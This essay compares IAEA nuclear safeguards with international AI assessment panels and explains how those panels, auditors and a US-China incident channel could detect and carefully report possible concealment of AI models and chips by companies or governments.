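Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, an earlier attack on a suspected weapons program, had mixed results. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid made Iraq's leaders more committed to a bomb and led them to pursue it in secret.

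Throughout the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found the accounts of it largely in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, including in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were visiting. The scale of the program emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

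The inspectors had determined whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol to help inspectors check completeness. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force.

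South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, its government told the IAEA that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. I think that was a sensible response to a late admission, unlike American analysts' reaction to Iraq's admissions in 1995.

The agency also uses information from its member states' intelligence services, but tests it first. In 1992 its own samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites then supported the agency's case for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In 2003 the United States gave the agency documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Its experts soon found errors showing that the documents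 were forged, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council on 7 March.

ElBaradei also reported that inspectors had so far found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, but he did not tell the council that no program existed.

The IAEA makes the same distinction in its yearly findings. For a state without an Additional Protocol, it normally concludes only that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with one, it also reports whether it has found any sign of undeclared material or activities. It draws the strongest conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, only if it has found no such sign and has completed a broader evaluation of the whole state. It does so for about 70 states a year. For the other states with a protocol, it reports that the evaluation is continuing.

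### What the AI panels may do

The two international bodies that assess AI have nothing like these powers.

| | IAEA | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Its statute and agreements with individual states | A request by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Task | Verify the peaceful use of nuclear material | Summarise evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
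| Right to inspect | Yes | No | No |
| If a subject refuses access | The board can go to the Security Council | The writers can describe the gap | The panel can describe the gap |

Neither AI body tells governments what policies to adopt. The Safety Report's writers take comments from advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but they have the final say on the text. The UN panel has 40 members who serve as individuals and produce a yearly summary. The General Assembly limited its work to non-military AI, so a secret military program would be outside its remit even if there were good evidence of one. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

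An AI panel cannot yet reach even the weakest conclusion on the IAEA's scale, because nobody has given it the right to check the chips and models that companies declare. It can still follow the agency in asking whether a company's account is complete as well as correct, and in putting the same questions to every company. If a government offers it secret intelligence, the panel can use it to decide what to ask about, but should not rely on it before checking it or finding support elsewhere.

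### Auditors and an incident channel

Outside auditors may soon see more than either panel. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

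The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The auditors' task is not entirely clear. Under the accord, they assess whether the controls work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes their job as "to monitor model safety", which could involve testing the models. An auditor who only reviews the controls on models the company has listed might never learn of an unlisted model.

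Suppose a panel has a 10 per cent suspicion that a company is hiding a model. If the auditor can see every model in training and would report a hidden one 80 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the suspicion to about 2 per cent. If the auditor would report it only 10 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 9 per cent. The panel therefore needs to know what the auditor could examine, and whether it can find out depends on the company's willingness to publish the terms of the audit.

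An auditor's independence matters as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warned in September that claims about AI safety still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. Under the accord, companies will still choose their assessors. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for stricter terms. It asks that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies, take no payment that depends on their findings, control what they write, and disclose their methods, findings and access. A panel could give much more weight to a report from an auditor that met these conditions.

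The United States and China are setting up a different kind of channel. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). But by 10 November Bessent was saying that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

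EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Until they do, a panel can learn very little from a lack of alerts. A hidden model that works as its developers intended might never cause an incident.

The channel may be most useful for preventing false alarms. A government that sees something odd could ask about it privately, which would risk far less than making an accusation or escalating. The answer might be false, so it should seldom settle the matter by itself, but it could give the government something to check. Scientific panels probably won't see these exchanges unless the governments publish them.

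### How to write about a gap

For now, a panel will often have to report that it does not know something and that concealment is one possible reason. The example sentences below, with invented facts, show how to do this without alleging concealment.

| Finding | What the panel could write |
|---|---|
| A company declines to answer | "We asked 12 companies how many chips they use. Seven declined, including this one. Commercial secrecy and an undeclared program could each explain a refusal, and we cannot tell which applies." |
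| Two figures disagree | "The ministry reports 40,000 chips, while manufacturers' records imply 55,000. Resale abroad, different counting dates or undeclared use could explain the difference. We asked the ministry on 3 March and had no reply by 1 June." |
| A search finds nothing | "We found no sign of a stronger unreleased model. We could not examine the company's internal models, and estimate that our search would detect one about 10 per cent of the time." |
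| A suspicion remains | "We think it 20 to 35 per cent likely that the program is substantially stronger than reported. Access to the site's electricity records would do most to change this estimate." |

The first example includes how many other companies declined to disclose their chip counts. If the panel wrote only that one company "refused to disclose" its count, readers would assume that refusal was unusual. The third example gives the chance of detection because many readers would otherwise take "no sign" to mean "no model". "We cannot rule out concealment" is best avoided because it is true of every company.

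Numerical probabilities also prevent a common misunderstanding, where people use the same words to mean different odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

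Before publishing, the panel should send the passage to the company or ministry and allow time for a reply, because an honest subject may be able to explain the discrepancy quickly. Sending the passage would also warn a dishonest subject, so the panel should first save copies of any public evidence that might disappear.

### Whether scientists should judge motives

Some scientists will object that a scientific body should not judge motives, because its members are experts in computing or economics and have no special skill in reading a ministry's intentions. Governments might accuse them of taking sides, and companies might stop answering their questions. A panel that loses access over one doubtful suspicion will know less about everything else. F should include the harm from these accusations and from lost access.

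But a panel cannot avoid the question by accepting every figure as given. That would assume that nobody ever misleads the panel, and would systematically favour subjects that do. Leaving out every figure the panel cannot verify would be more neutral, but would remove much of what anyone knows about the leading models.

A panel could instead publish conditional estimates. It might write that a country is a year behind if its declared chip count is complete, and six months behind if the count omits a third of its chips. Readers could then decide how likely an omission is. This suits a panel whose members cannot agree, but it leaves the hardest judgement to governments, which have rivalries and their own secret sources.

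The IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations offers a better way to divide the work. The panel can judge whether a figure is likely to be complete, whether it is probably too high or too low if it is wrong, and who could check it. The panel may need to consider incentives to do this, and it can describe them openly, in the same terms for every subject. Regulators and courts should decide whether someone meant to deceive, because they can demand documents and question witnesses. The panel will then have no accusation to withdraw if the missing chips later turn up in a cloud company's data centre, though it will have to correct a number.
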